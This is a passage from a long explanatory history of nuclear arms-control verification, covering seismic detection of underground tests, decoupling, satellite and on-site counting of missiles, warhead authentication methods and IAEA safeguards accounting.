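The British plan also relied on a poor method of telling explosions from earthquakes. When the first P wave arrives, an explosion should push the ground upward at every distant station, while an earthquake should pull it down at some of them. However, background noise often hides this first movement. After more American tests in October 1958, US officials said that the planned network could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more.

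Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, the true number was about zero. Romney thought about 20,000 earthquakes a year reached magnitude 4, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He also underestimated how sensitive the network would be and how strong a signal an explosion would produce.

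### The deadlock of 1963

In 1960 the United States proposed that a ban on underground tests cover only those above seismic magnitude 4.75, and the Soviet Union accepted that limit provided that both sides also temporarily stopped smaller tests. American experts believed that magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about 20 kilotons. It later proved to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 in Kazakhstan, so the treaty would have restricted Soviet testing far more than American testing.

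Early explosions gave clues that rock differed this much from place to place. In March 1960 the Soviet Union set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported signals as strong as those from a 5-kiloton explosion in Nevada. The physicist Albert Latter refused to accept the claim without more details. In December 1961 a 3-kiloton American test in New Mexico salt produced clearly larger signals than a 5-kiloton test in Nevada.

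By then the main dispute was about inspections. In 1961 the United States wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. After the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy reduced the American demand to between eight and ten, while Khrushchev held to two or three. In Richards and Zavales's account, the figures of seven and three, which people often remember as the deadlock over inspections, were numbers of unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil. American negotiators thought seven stations might be enough, and the Soviet side had agreed to only three when private talks ended in January 1963.

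The governments were close on the number of inspections but disagreed about their purpose. Soviet leaders saw them as a cover for espionage. Many American politicians thought that a treaty with few inspections would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. Even if the governments had agreed on a number, they might not have reached a treaty, because Kennedy probably lacked the Senate votes for a complete ban.

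In July 1963 the two governments and Britain agreed to ban tests everywhere except underground. The treaty does not mention verification because the parties assumed each could rely on its national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensors it controls. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

### Project Vela

The dispute transformed seismology. Before 1960 the US government spent about $0.7 million a year on basic research in the field. In 1959 a panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year, and the Pentagon's research agency started Project Vela. The project included a network of about 125 standardized stations around the world, whose records later helped geologists develop the theory of plate tectonics.

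Vela's researchers found that a seismometer in a deep borehole could be five to ten times as sensitive as one on the surface. They also lowered the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to about 40. By August 1962 they expected only 10 to 15 events of that size a year to remain unidentified, and American and British delegates said they would accept fewer inspections.

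The most useful discovery, that explosions produce unusually weak surface waves relative to their body waves, came too late for the negotiators. Several seismologists noticed this in the early 1960s, and with the new network they could use the difference to identify events worldwide down to magnitude 4.5. A later study found that 90 percent of events above that size could be identified as earthquakes because they were deep or well out to sea, and that the other 10 percent could be classified by comparing their surface-wave and body-wave magnitudes.

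Richards and Zavales conclude, with hindsight, that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level Washington wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network planned in Geneva. They estimate that the planned network would have been about ten times better still, and add that the stations of the 1960s would have needed reinforcement in Europe and Asia. Kennedy's advisers could not have known in 1963 that the new method would work. But once it did, governments did not resume negotiating a complete ban until 1994, apart from brief talks in the late 1970s.

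### The charges of Soviet cheating

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 after the defense secretary insisted on it. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification* that stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits, and they think officials chose the highest because it interfered least with American weapons programs.

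Both governments began to observe the limit in 1976, and the Air Force's monitoring center soon reported Soviet tests well above it. In 1977 the center's scientific reviewers agreed that the estimates needed a correction for the difference between Nevada and Kazakhstan. To avoid underestimating any Soviet test, they recommended only about half the correction the data supported.

The government's constants are classified, but the published ones show roughly how large the effect was. Half the difference between 4.05 and 4.45 is 0.20, so the analysts would in effect have used 4.25 for Kazakhstan. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like one of about 280, and any Soviet test above about 81 kilotons would appear to break the treaty. During the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, the estimated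 yields of a few Soviet tests still exceed 150 kilotons, but no more than random error would produce if every test had been legal.

Officials also misrepresented the random error. They described estimates of Soviet yields as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told senators in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really be as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test has only about a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or less, and the same chance of being measured at 600 or more. The chance that two such tests would both measure within the 150-kiloton limit is about 1 in 1,600 (1/40 × 1/40).

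Seismologists could have reduced the random error by combining P waves, surface waves and waves trapped in the Earth's crust. If each of *Z* independent methods has an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is *K* to the power 1/√*Z*. If *K* is 2, two methods give a combined factor of 1.6, and three give 1.5. Averaging does not help if the constant *a* is wrong, because every measurement is then off in the same direction. Seismologists can correct *a* by calibration, in which the testing country gives the yields of some past explosions. The treaty required both countries to exchange such data once they ratified it, but the United States put off ratification, and they did not exchange the data until 1988.

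Van der Vink and Paine charge that opponents of a complete test ban exploited these doubts to delay one. In 1987, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the plan, while a Pentagon official complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

The administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about 10 meters from the bomb and estimate the yield from how fast the expanding shock wave crushes the cable. CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test, because someone has to drill the hole beforehand. Frank Gaffney, a former senior Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some people in government saw this as an advantage, since time spent on CORRTEX would help them fend off demands for a complete test ban.

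Paine was not neutral, because he had worked in Congress on legislation to limit testing and later joined the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that was helping to monitor Soviet tests. The reviewers could also have made only half the correction out of honest caution, since missing a violation seemed worse to them than reporting a false one. Gaffney's statement is stronger evidence, because he opposed a test ban and had no reason to invent an embarrassing motive for his own side.

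### The 1986 stations and the joint experiment

In 1979, the United States proposed putting a seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet Union agreed within months. After the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, the United States restricted technology exports and withdrew the offer.

Private scientists got further. In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, proposed seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, got the Soviet government's approval over a weekend. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on July 9 and began to set up three stations around the Soviet site, which eventually had seismometers in boreholes 100 meters deep. Soviet seismologists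 went to Nevada two years later. The teams also set off chemical explosions to measure how well the rock near each site transmitted seismic waves.

The stations showed that Moscow was willing to allow foreign instruments near its test site. They had a quick but limited effect in Washington. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt American tests above 1 kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same, but the Senate did not support a moratorium until 1992. President Reagan never joined Gorbachev's moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

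In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried out CORRTEX at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. Several dozen Soviet scientists watched the American test in Nevada. CORRTEX measured its yield at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations measured 140. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the Americans' favorite method showed they had cheated. Both results were consistent with a legal test, however, because CORRTEX was accurate only to within about 30 percent. The experiment gave little support to the claim that CORRTEX was clearly better than seismology, but it did establish that each country would let the other take measurements at its test site. In September 1990 the U.S. Senate approved the 1974 treaty without opposition.

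### The monitoring system of the 1996 treaty

The law that halted American testing in 1992 also required the government to negotiate a complete ban. The resulting Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for a worldwide network of 321 stations. The treaty is not in force, but an organization in Vienna runs the network.

| Network | Planned stations | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Seismic waves, with data sent continuously |
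| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | Seismic waves, with data sent on request |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-frequency sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, radioactive xenon gas |

The organization had certified 264 stations by February 2011, up from three in October 2000. It sends data to the member states, which decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. The National Research Council judged that the United States could monitor tests better with its own classified system, but could not easily show the results to other governments. Data from the international network are useful partly because every government can check them.

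The smallest explosion that seismometers can detect depends heavily on distance. The National Research Council gave these unclassified estimates for an explosion in close contact with the surrounding rock:

| Position of the stations | Smallest detectable magnitude | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|
| Far away, across the globe | 3.8 | 135 to 250 tons |
| Within 1,600 kilometers | 2.8 | 6 to 25 tons |
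| Next to the test site | 2.2 | 5 tons |

Lowering the detection threshold increases the number of earthquakes that analysts must distinguish from explosions. About 7,000 earthquakes a year exceed magnitude 4, and about 60,000 exceed magnitude 3. Yield estimates also depend on the material around the explosion. For a given magnitude, the yield could be ten times the hard-rock estimate if the bomb went off in deep, dry sediment, or a tenth of it in water-saturated ground.

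The first two of North Korea's six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 gave the network its first real trial. Stations in Australia, Europe, North America and Asia promptly detected the test of October 9, 2006, which Hafemeister puts at only 0.6 kilotons. The ratio of its P waves to its S waves clearly identified it as an explosion. The second test, in 2009, was no harder to detect. But North Korea announced both tests, and other governments were watching it closely, so these detections do not show how the network would handle a country that tried to hide a test. Seismology also can't tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size. Below a few kilotons, proving that an explosion was nuclear may require radioactive debris or an on-site inspection.

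### Muffled explosions

A government could try to hide a test by decoupling, which means firing the bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. The cavity spreads the blast's pressure over its walls, so the rock springs back instead of being crushed or cracked. Latter, who worked at RAND, presented the theory in 1959 and calculated that decoupling could weaken a signal by a factor of up to 300. The physicist Hans Bethe recalled that the Soviet delegates "seemed stunned" that Americans thought them capable of cheating on that scale. They asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways around it.

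Berkner's panel estimated that muffling a test in a cavity would reduce its seismic signal by a factor of about ten. Chemical explosions in cavities in 1960 confirmed that muffling works but indicated a factor well below 300. Later estimates for low-frequency waves are about 70. Muffling works less well at high frequencies, and Hafemeister gives a factor of 12 at 10 cycles a second. Nearby stations can record these frequencies, so they have a better chance of detecting a muffled test.

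Digging the cavity is hard as well. In 1962 American planners expected a cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to build it, although they were not trying to keep the work secret.

A 2002 National Academy of Sciences study concluded that nobody could be confident of hiding a fully muffled explosion larger than 1 or 2 kilotons. The formula for Kazakhstan helps explain this limit. A 2-kiloton test there would normally have a magnitude of about 4.7. Muffling by a factor of 70 would lower that to about 2.8, roughly the smallest magnitude that stations within 1,600 kilometers can detect. In rock that absorbs as much energy as Nevada's, the same muffled test would reach only about 2.4, so detection depends on geology as well as instruments.

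Whether this is good enough depends on what a country could learn from tests below 1 or 2 kilotons. In 1962 Paul Nitze, then an assistant defense secretary, warned that even a threshold of 1.5 to 3 kilotons would let the Soviet Union study most of the important principles of weapons design. Hafemeister argues that smaller yields have less military significance. Politicians have to decide how much undetected testing would matter once seismologists have measured the detection threshold.

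### The American allegations against China

On June 22, 2020, one of the treaty network's stations in Kazakhstan recorded a weak signal from the direction of Lop Nur, China's former nuclear test site, about 450 miles away. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the event had a magnitude of 2.75 and was very unlikely to be anything but a single explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020* reported that he ruled out mining and a natural earthquake. Another American official, Thomas DiNanno, said China had used decoupling to conceal the test, according to NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart*. China denies the charge and says Washington wants a pretext to resume its own testing.

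The public evidence doesn't settle whether the event was a nuclear test. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organization that monitors nuclear tests, told NPR that the ratio of the seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But only one station had recorded the weak signal, and he thought a natural event was still possible. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organization, said the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart and that nobody could confidently establish the cause from those data alone. A second event does not rule out a test, but it fits poorly with Yeaw's description of a single explosion. Von Hippel and colleagues also call the seismic evidence ambiguous, and add that the Trump administration has accused Russia of small tests too, without publishing any evidence.

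Even if the event was a nuclear explosion, its yield is very uncertain. The formulas for Lop Nur, which transmits seismic waves about as well as Kazakhstan, give roughly 5 to 20 tons for a magnitude of 2.75 if the bomb was in close contact with the rock. If China muffled the signal by a factor of 70, the yield could have been about 1.5 kilotons, within the range the academy thought a country might be able to hide.

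The allegation has prompted new research. On September 30, 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the charges against China. Such experiments can help analysts interpret future signals, but they cannot provide a second station's record of the 2020 event.

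The 1996 treaty would allow inspectors to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers at Lop Nur for physical evidence, but only once it is in force. That requires ratification by nine more countries, including the United States and China.

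## Counting weapons by satellite and inspection

To learn how many missiles the other had, the United States and the Soviet Union relied first on satellite photographs and later also sent inspectors to each other's bases and factories. They counted silos, submarines, bombers and eventually the objects on top of missiles, but no treaty has let inspectors measure a warhead to confirm that it was genuine.

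### The end of the missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many American politicians believed it was also far ahead in long-range missiles. A 1959 intelligence estimate projected that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The evidence was limited because U-2 spy planes had photographed only parts of the country. President Eisenhower ended the flights after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

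The first Corona satellite to return photographs of Soviet territory flew on August 18, 1960. Thirteen months later, the intelligence agencies lowered their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers from 50–100 to 10–25, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the Soviet test range, so analysts knew what to look for. They found two of the five confirmed or possible complexes in places they had not suspected, and found no complexes at many of the sites they had.

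The new figure was still uncertain. The analysts thought they had good coverage of just over half of the areas where the missiles were most likely to be, and the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, putting the number of launchers at about 50. Censors have blacked out the lines that name the source of the new evidence, but the CIA later reprinted the estimate in a collection of Corona documents. The new evidence also confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe.

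Better information showed that the missile gap favored the United States and that earlier fears had been exaggerated, but the country still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

### Why treaties counted launchers

American analysts began counting launchers instead of missiles in late 1959 because launchers mattered more militarily, according to a CIA history (1975). A country can fire only as many missiles at once as it has launchers, and reloading takes hours. Launchers are also easier to see than missiles. Digging a silo takes many months, and a missile submarine sits in the open while workers fit it out. A finished missile fits inside a shed, and a warhead is even smaller.

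*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why the treaties left out warheads. The treaties were meant to prevent a surprise attack that would destroy the other side's forces, and a warhead in storage could not take part in one.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspectors to check, but the proposal failed. The Soviet Union rejected inspections, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept them either. SALT I, signed in 1972, needed no inspectors because it limited silos and submarine launch tubes, which satellites could count. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), uses these two negotiations to test its theory of arms control.

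Counting launchers gave little information about how many warheads their missiles carried. If a country with 100 silos replaced its single-warhead missiles with missiles carrying ten warheads each, it would have 1,000 warheads, but satellite images would still show 100 silos. The United States and the Soviet Union were both moving to multiple-warhead missiles in the 1970s. SALT II dealt with this through a counting rule, an agreed assumption used in place of something neither side could observe. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted against a separate ceiling of 1,200, whatever its missile actually carried.

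### The rule against interfering with satellites

In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected Eisenhower's proposal for mutual observation flights as a cover for spying. In 1972 it agreed to tolerate observation from space. Under Article V of SALT I (text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists), each side was to check compliance with its own national technical means. Each promised not to interfere with the other's or use "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede verification. The companion treaty on missile defenses contained the same promises.

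The rule protected satellites from attack or jamming and banned hiding a silo under a roof to evade the count. Neither country had to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already had a roof could keep it.

American satellites photographed a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983, but the images did not settle its purpose. The United States called the radar a violation of the 1972 treaty, which allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's periphery, facing outward. Some American officials suspected that it was meant to guide interceptors. In 1987 a Soviet physicist arranged for an American delegation to visit. Von Hippel and colleagues write that the visitors found no protection against nearby nuclear explosions, and that the spacing of the receivers implied a wavelength too long for directing a battle. The radar was for early warning, but its location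 violated the treaty. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the Soviet Union began to tear the radar down.

### Inspectors at bases and factories

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned missiles that satellites could not reliably count, because they were small and their mobile launchers could move at night. Inspectors therefore checked each side's initial declaration, watched the missiles being destroyed, confirmed that bases had closed and made visits at short notice. Each side could also keep inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's factories.

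The Soviet factory posed a problem because it also made the SS-25, a legal missile with the same first stage as the banned SS-20. Opening every canister would have exposed the SS-25's design, so American engineers built an X-ray scanner for the gate that measured the second stage, where the two missiles differed. Soviet officials later complained that the scanner's images were several centimeters larger than the agreement allowed.

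START I applied inspection to the long-range missiles and bombers that both sides considered vital. Its inspection protocol was 74 pages long. Mayhew and colleagues describe the principle as tracking each weapon from the time it enters the count until its owner destroys or converts it. Each side regularly sent the other a list of its weapons and their locations, reported changes, and let inspectors check a sample.

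| Treaty | How the other side checked | How warheads counted |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Satellites and other national technical means | Not at all |
| SALT II | The same | Separate ceilings for types of missile tested with several warheads |
| INF | Satellites, inspections and monitoring at factory gates | Not at all; the treaty eliminated only missiles and launchers |
| START I | Data exchange, inspections, factory monitoring and missile telemetry | A fixed number for each type of missile |
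| New START | Data exchange, inspections and some telemetry | The actual number on each deployed missile; one for each deployed bomber |

Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a missile sends by radio during a test flight, such as its acceleration and the moment each stage separates. Analysts can use it to work out how much weight the missile can carry and how many warheads it releases. START I required the two sides to exchange recordings of these signals and, with few exceptions, banned encryption. New START reduced the exchange to at most five launches a year.

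Unique identifiers made it harder to pass off one missile as another. START I required serial numbers on missiles for mobile launchers, and New START extended the requirement to every long-range missile and heavy bomber. If inspectors found a number that was not on the declared list, or was listed at another base, the inspected country had to explain it.

New START also counted the warheads actually on each missile, whereas START I had assigned a fixed number to each missile type. At a missile or submarine base, inspectors chose one missile and the crew opened its nose. Covers hid the shapes of the objects inside but not their number. If the host said an object was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector, but they never tested whether the others were real warheads.

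Bomber weapons were harder to count because bombers normally carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime. New START counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry 20 cruise missiles. A country could therefore comply with the limit of 1,550 warheads while having several hundred more available for its aircraft.

The treaty allowed ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons. If a government put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and each inspection checked one missile at random, ten inspections would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and twenty would have an 88 percent chance. A government that wanted a large, lasting advantage would probably be caught, though a small violation could go unnoticed.

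Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the systems that verified INF, START I and New START, though undetected violations would be missing from this record. Detecting a suspected violation did not prevent the INF Treaty from collapsing. Its inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later used its own intelligence to conclude that Russia had developed a banned missile, which Russia denied while making accusations of its own. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to the governments' failure to make full use of the commission that was supposed to resolve such disputes.

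### The problem of measuring a warhead

The INF Treaty let each side keep the warheads from its destroyed missiles. According to von Hippel and colleagues, a Reagan administration official told the Senate in 1988 that verifying warhead destruction would be too intrusive. Detectors can pick up radiation from plutonium and uranium, but that radiation also carries information about the warhead's design. The energies of the gamma rays reveal which isotopes are present, and how the surrounding material absorbs them gives clues to its thickness. Neutron measurements can help estimate the amount of plutonium.

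Radiation might show whether a weapon was nuclear. The Soviet Union wanted to limit American cruise missiles at sea, and American negotiators replied that nobody could distinguish nuclear missiles from conventional ones without intrusive inspections. Soviet and American physicists tested this claim in the Black Sea on July 5, 1989, on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, which had a nuclear-armed cruise missile in one of its launchers. A Soviet detector on a helicopter picked up neutrons from the warhead up to 70 meters away. They came from plutonium-240, an isotope that warheads contain in small amounts. On deck, scientists from both countries also measured the warhead's gamma rays.

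The experiment showed that a warhead could be detected at close range, but the scientists knew where it was, and the Soviet navy was not trying to hide it. A crew could shield a warhead with material that absorbs neutrons, and a reading from a helicopter would not show how many warheads a ship carried. Soviet physicists later disclosed that they had flown the detector over American ships.

Engineers then looked for ways to measure a warhead without showing the inspector the measurements. In the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed an information barrier, a sealed system that analyzes the radiation and displays only a yes or no answer. It could show, for example, whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether the amount exceeded an agreed threshold.

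The host of such a system needs to be sure that it does not record secrets, and the inspector needs to be sure that the host has not rigged it to give a positive result. The project lost political support before the partners had settled how inspectors would authenticate the equipment. The test is also easy to fool in principle, since a lump of weapons-grade plutonium that is not a warhead could pass.

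A zero-knowledge test avoids both problems by never recording the secret. Physicists at Princeton and their colleagues proposed one in 2014. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and strikes a grid of detectors. This would produce a revealing image, so the host secretly preloads each detector with the count that a genuine warhead would block. Suppose 1,000 neutrons would reach each detector with nothing in the way. If 300 get through a dense part of the warhead and 800 get through a thinner part, the host preloads the detectors behind them with 700 and 200. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, and the inspector sees a blank image. A fake that let 400 neutrons through the dense part would produce a reading of 1,100 there.

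The host could cheat by preparing detectors to match a fake. The inspector therefore tests the object alongside a warhead already accepted as genuine and randomly chooses which set of detectors to place behind each. A cheating host has a 1 in 2 chance of going uncaught in each round, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of going uncaught in all ten of ten rounds.

In 2016 the Princeton group showed with steel and aluminum cubes that the method could distinguish matching objects from different ones without revealing their arrangement. Two years later a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used gamma rays and a foil of secret composition to distinguish uranium stand-ins for warheads from fakes. Both were laboratory tests without real warheads. Both methods need one trusted warhead for comparison. Inspectors might choose it at random from a deployed missile, because a country is unlikely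 to put fakes on weapons it relies on.

Even a perfect test would not show how many warheads a country had kept elsewhere. In a study for Congress, the US Department of Energy raised this objection and questioned the value of verified dismantlement while the size of the Soviet stockpile was uncertain.

### Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare

States could save money by agreeing to limit weapons, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. Each side must see enough of the other's weapons to trust the agreement, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that would help an enemy in a war.

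In their model, one state may secretly try to build new weapons while the other watches. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, an agreement can deter cheating if

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*))*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

*λ* is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit of having the agreement, *G* is the gain from the new weapons, and *k* is the cost of trying to build them. The left side is what the cheater expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. With invented values of *λ* = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 60 and *k* = 1, *τ* must be at least 44 percent. If *G* is halved to 30, 11 percent is enough.

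This minimum is the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, which is the most access a state can grant before the other side would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no agreement is possible. But in the model, if access reveals only whether a state is complying, some agreement is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The task for engineers is therefore to build instruments that confirm compliance and reveal nothing else.

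After the 1991 Gulf War, the security office that hid Iraq's weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors could not investigate how the office hid the programs without learning how it protected him, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq obstructed inspections of the office and his palaces even after it had suspended the programs, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

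SALT I fits Coe and Vaynman's theory less neatly than they suggest. Their appendix credits the change since the failed freeze of 1964 to the launch of American spy satellites, but Corona had been flying since 1960. Improved cameras and coverage may have made the difference, though the military balance had changed too. Coe and Vaynman note that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers of weapons. By 1972 it had caught up in missile launchers, so it had more reason to accept a limit. The theory does explain well why SALT I limited launchers rather than missiles.

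The INF talks are better evidence. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere," then realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same right at American plants. Officials called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviet Union inspect a cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping inspections. Sandia began working on factory-gate monitoring after the first round of talks failed in 1983, and this narrower system made an agreement easier for both sides.

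Politics also changed between the two rounds. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the Soviet General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see the disorder in Soviet divisions, "all that shame." Gorbachev's civilian colleagues overruled the objection because they had decided that inspections would embarrass the military without endangering the country. The secrets had changed little since 1983, but the leaders now judged the risk differently. Coe and Vaynman count this new judgment as a milder trade-off, which makes their theory hard to refute, because almost any leader who accepts inspections must have decided they are safe enough.

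Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the design of a deal's monitoring matters only once both sides are open to a deal. Vaynman's later book, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), examines how uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make agreements possible. The trade-off is probably one common obstacle among several. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the spending better monitoring would have prevented.

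Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, found that nearly 40 percent of 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 had no oversight. Coe and Vaynman could answer that some of these governments were able to watch each other on their own, as the naval powers did between the world wars, when spies and newspapers could easily discover a new battleship.

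### Monitoring after February 2026

Most of New START's monitoring stopped years before the treaty expired. Inspections paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia stopped sending data when it suspended its participation in 2023, and the United States then withheld its own. When the treaty expired, its ban on interfering with satellites lapsed as well.

Satellites still provide much of the information that SALT I relied on. Private analysts can now do some of this work, and in 2021 they used commercial images to find more than 200 new silos under construction in western China. The images could not show which silos would hold missiles or how many warheads each missile would carry. The United States and Russia still notify each other of missile launches, and seismic monitoring for nuclear tests continues.

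The main loss is the ability to check how many warheads each missile carries. The Minuteman III, for example, was designed for three warheads but carried one during the last decade of New START. If the United States added more, Russian satellite images would show the same silos. The voluntary ceiling on missiles and bombers that ECFR has proposed would therefore be much easier to check from space than a limit on warheads, although mobile missiles would still be hard to count.

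## Accounting for plutonium and enriched uranium

Since the early 1960s, inspectors have measured the material that states could use to make nuclear warheads, although no arms control treaty has let inspectors measure a warhead itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, does this work in almost every country without nuclear weapons. Its safeguards are a system of accounts, seals, cameras and inspections meant to detect any use of civilian nuclear material for weapons.

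### Why the material is the bottleneck

Weapon designs can leak, as they did to the Soviet Union, and many countries can buy or build the explosives and electronics, but fissile material is much harder to get. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn various materials into finished metal parts for a weapon, assuming it had already built and tested everything else.

| Starting material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts |
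|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7 to 10 days |
| Metal of highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds or unused mixtures of either | The same | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either one inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. It allows for manufacturing losses but leaves little margin against skilled designers, since the Nagasaki bomb used only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

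Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove about 965 of the uranium-238 atoms to reach 20 percent uranium-235, 988 to reach 60 percent and 992 to reach 90 percent, the usual level for weapons. A state that holds uranium at 60 percent has therefore done nearly all the work of enriching it to weapons level.

Plutonium production is hard to hide. It takes a reactor, which gives off heat, and a chemical plant that dissolves intensely radioactive fuel behind thick shielding and releases telltale gases. Early enrichment plants were enormous and used a lot of electricity. A modern centrifuge plant is far smaller, needs little power and can operate underground, so inspectors have more trouble finding an undeclared one.

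### How safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons must declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities and give the IAEA design information for each plant, beginning when it decides to build. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Safeguards cover only selected civilian facilities in the five recognized nuclear powers, and only specified items in India, Israel and Pakistan. A state without nuclear weapons may temporarily remove material from safeguards to fuel a submarine.

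The operator of a plant then keeps a measured balance, much like a bank account. For each area of the plant, the amount missing at the end of a period is

missing = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The opening and closing stocks are physically measured. If an area handles only sealed items, such as fuel assemblies, the balance should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. In a plant that handles powders or liquids, the balance is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to pipes and vessels.

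Seals and cameras cover the time between inspections. Some seals contain a fiber-optic loop and a battery-powered circuit that logs each opening. Radiation detectors count used fuel as it leaves certain reactors or register material passing through a doorway. Some detectors send their readings to IAEA headquarters in Vienna.

Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports and measure a random sample of the material. The sample has to be large enough that a thief is unlikely to escape it by luck. If a store holds *N* similar containers and a thief would have to empty *D* of them to get a significant quantity, inspectors should check about

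*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

containers, where *β* is the chance of missing the theft that they are willing to accept. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium each, so a thief would need four. Inspectors must check 106 cans to have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one empty can, or 32 for a 50 percent chance. If the thief takes a little from many cans instead, inspectors need more precise measurements to notice.

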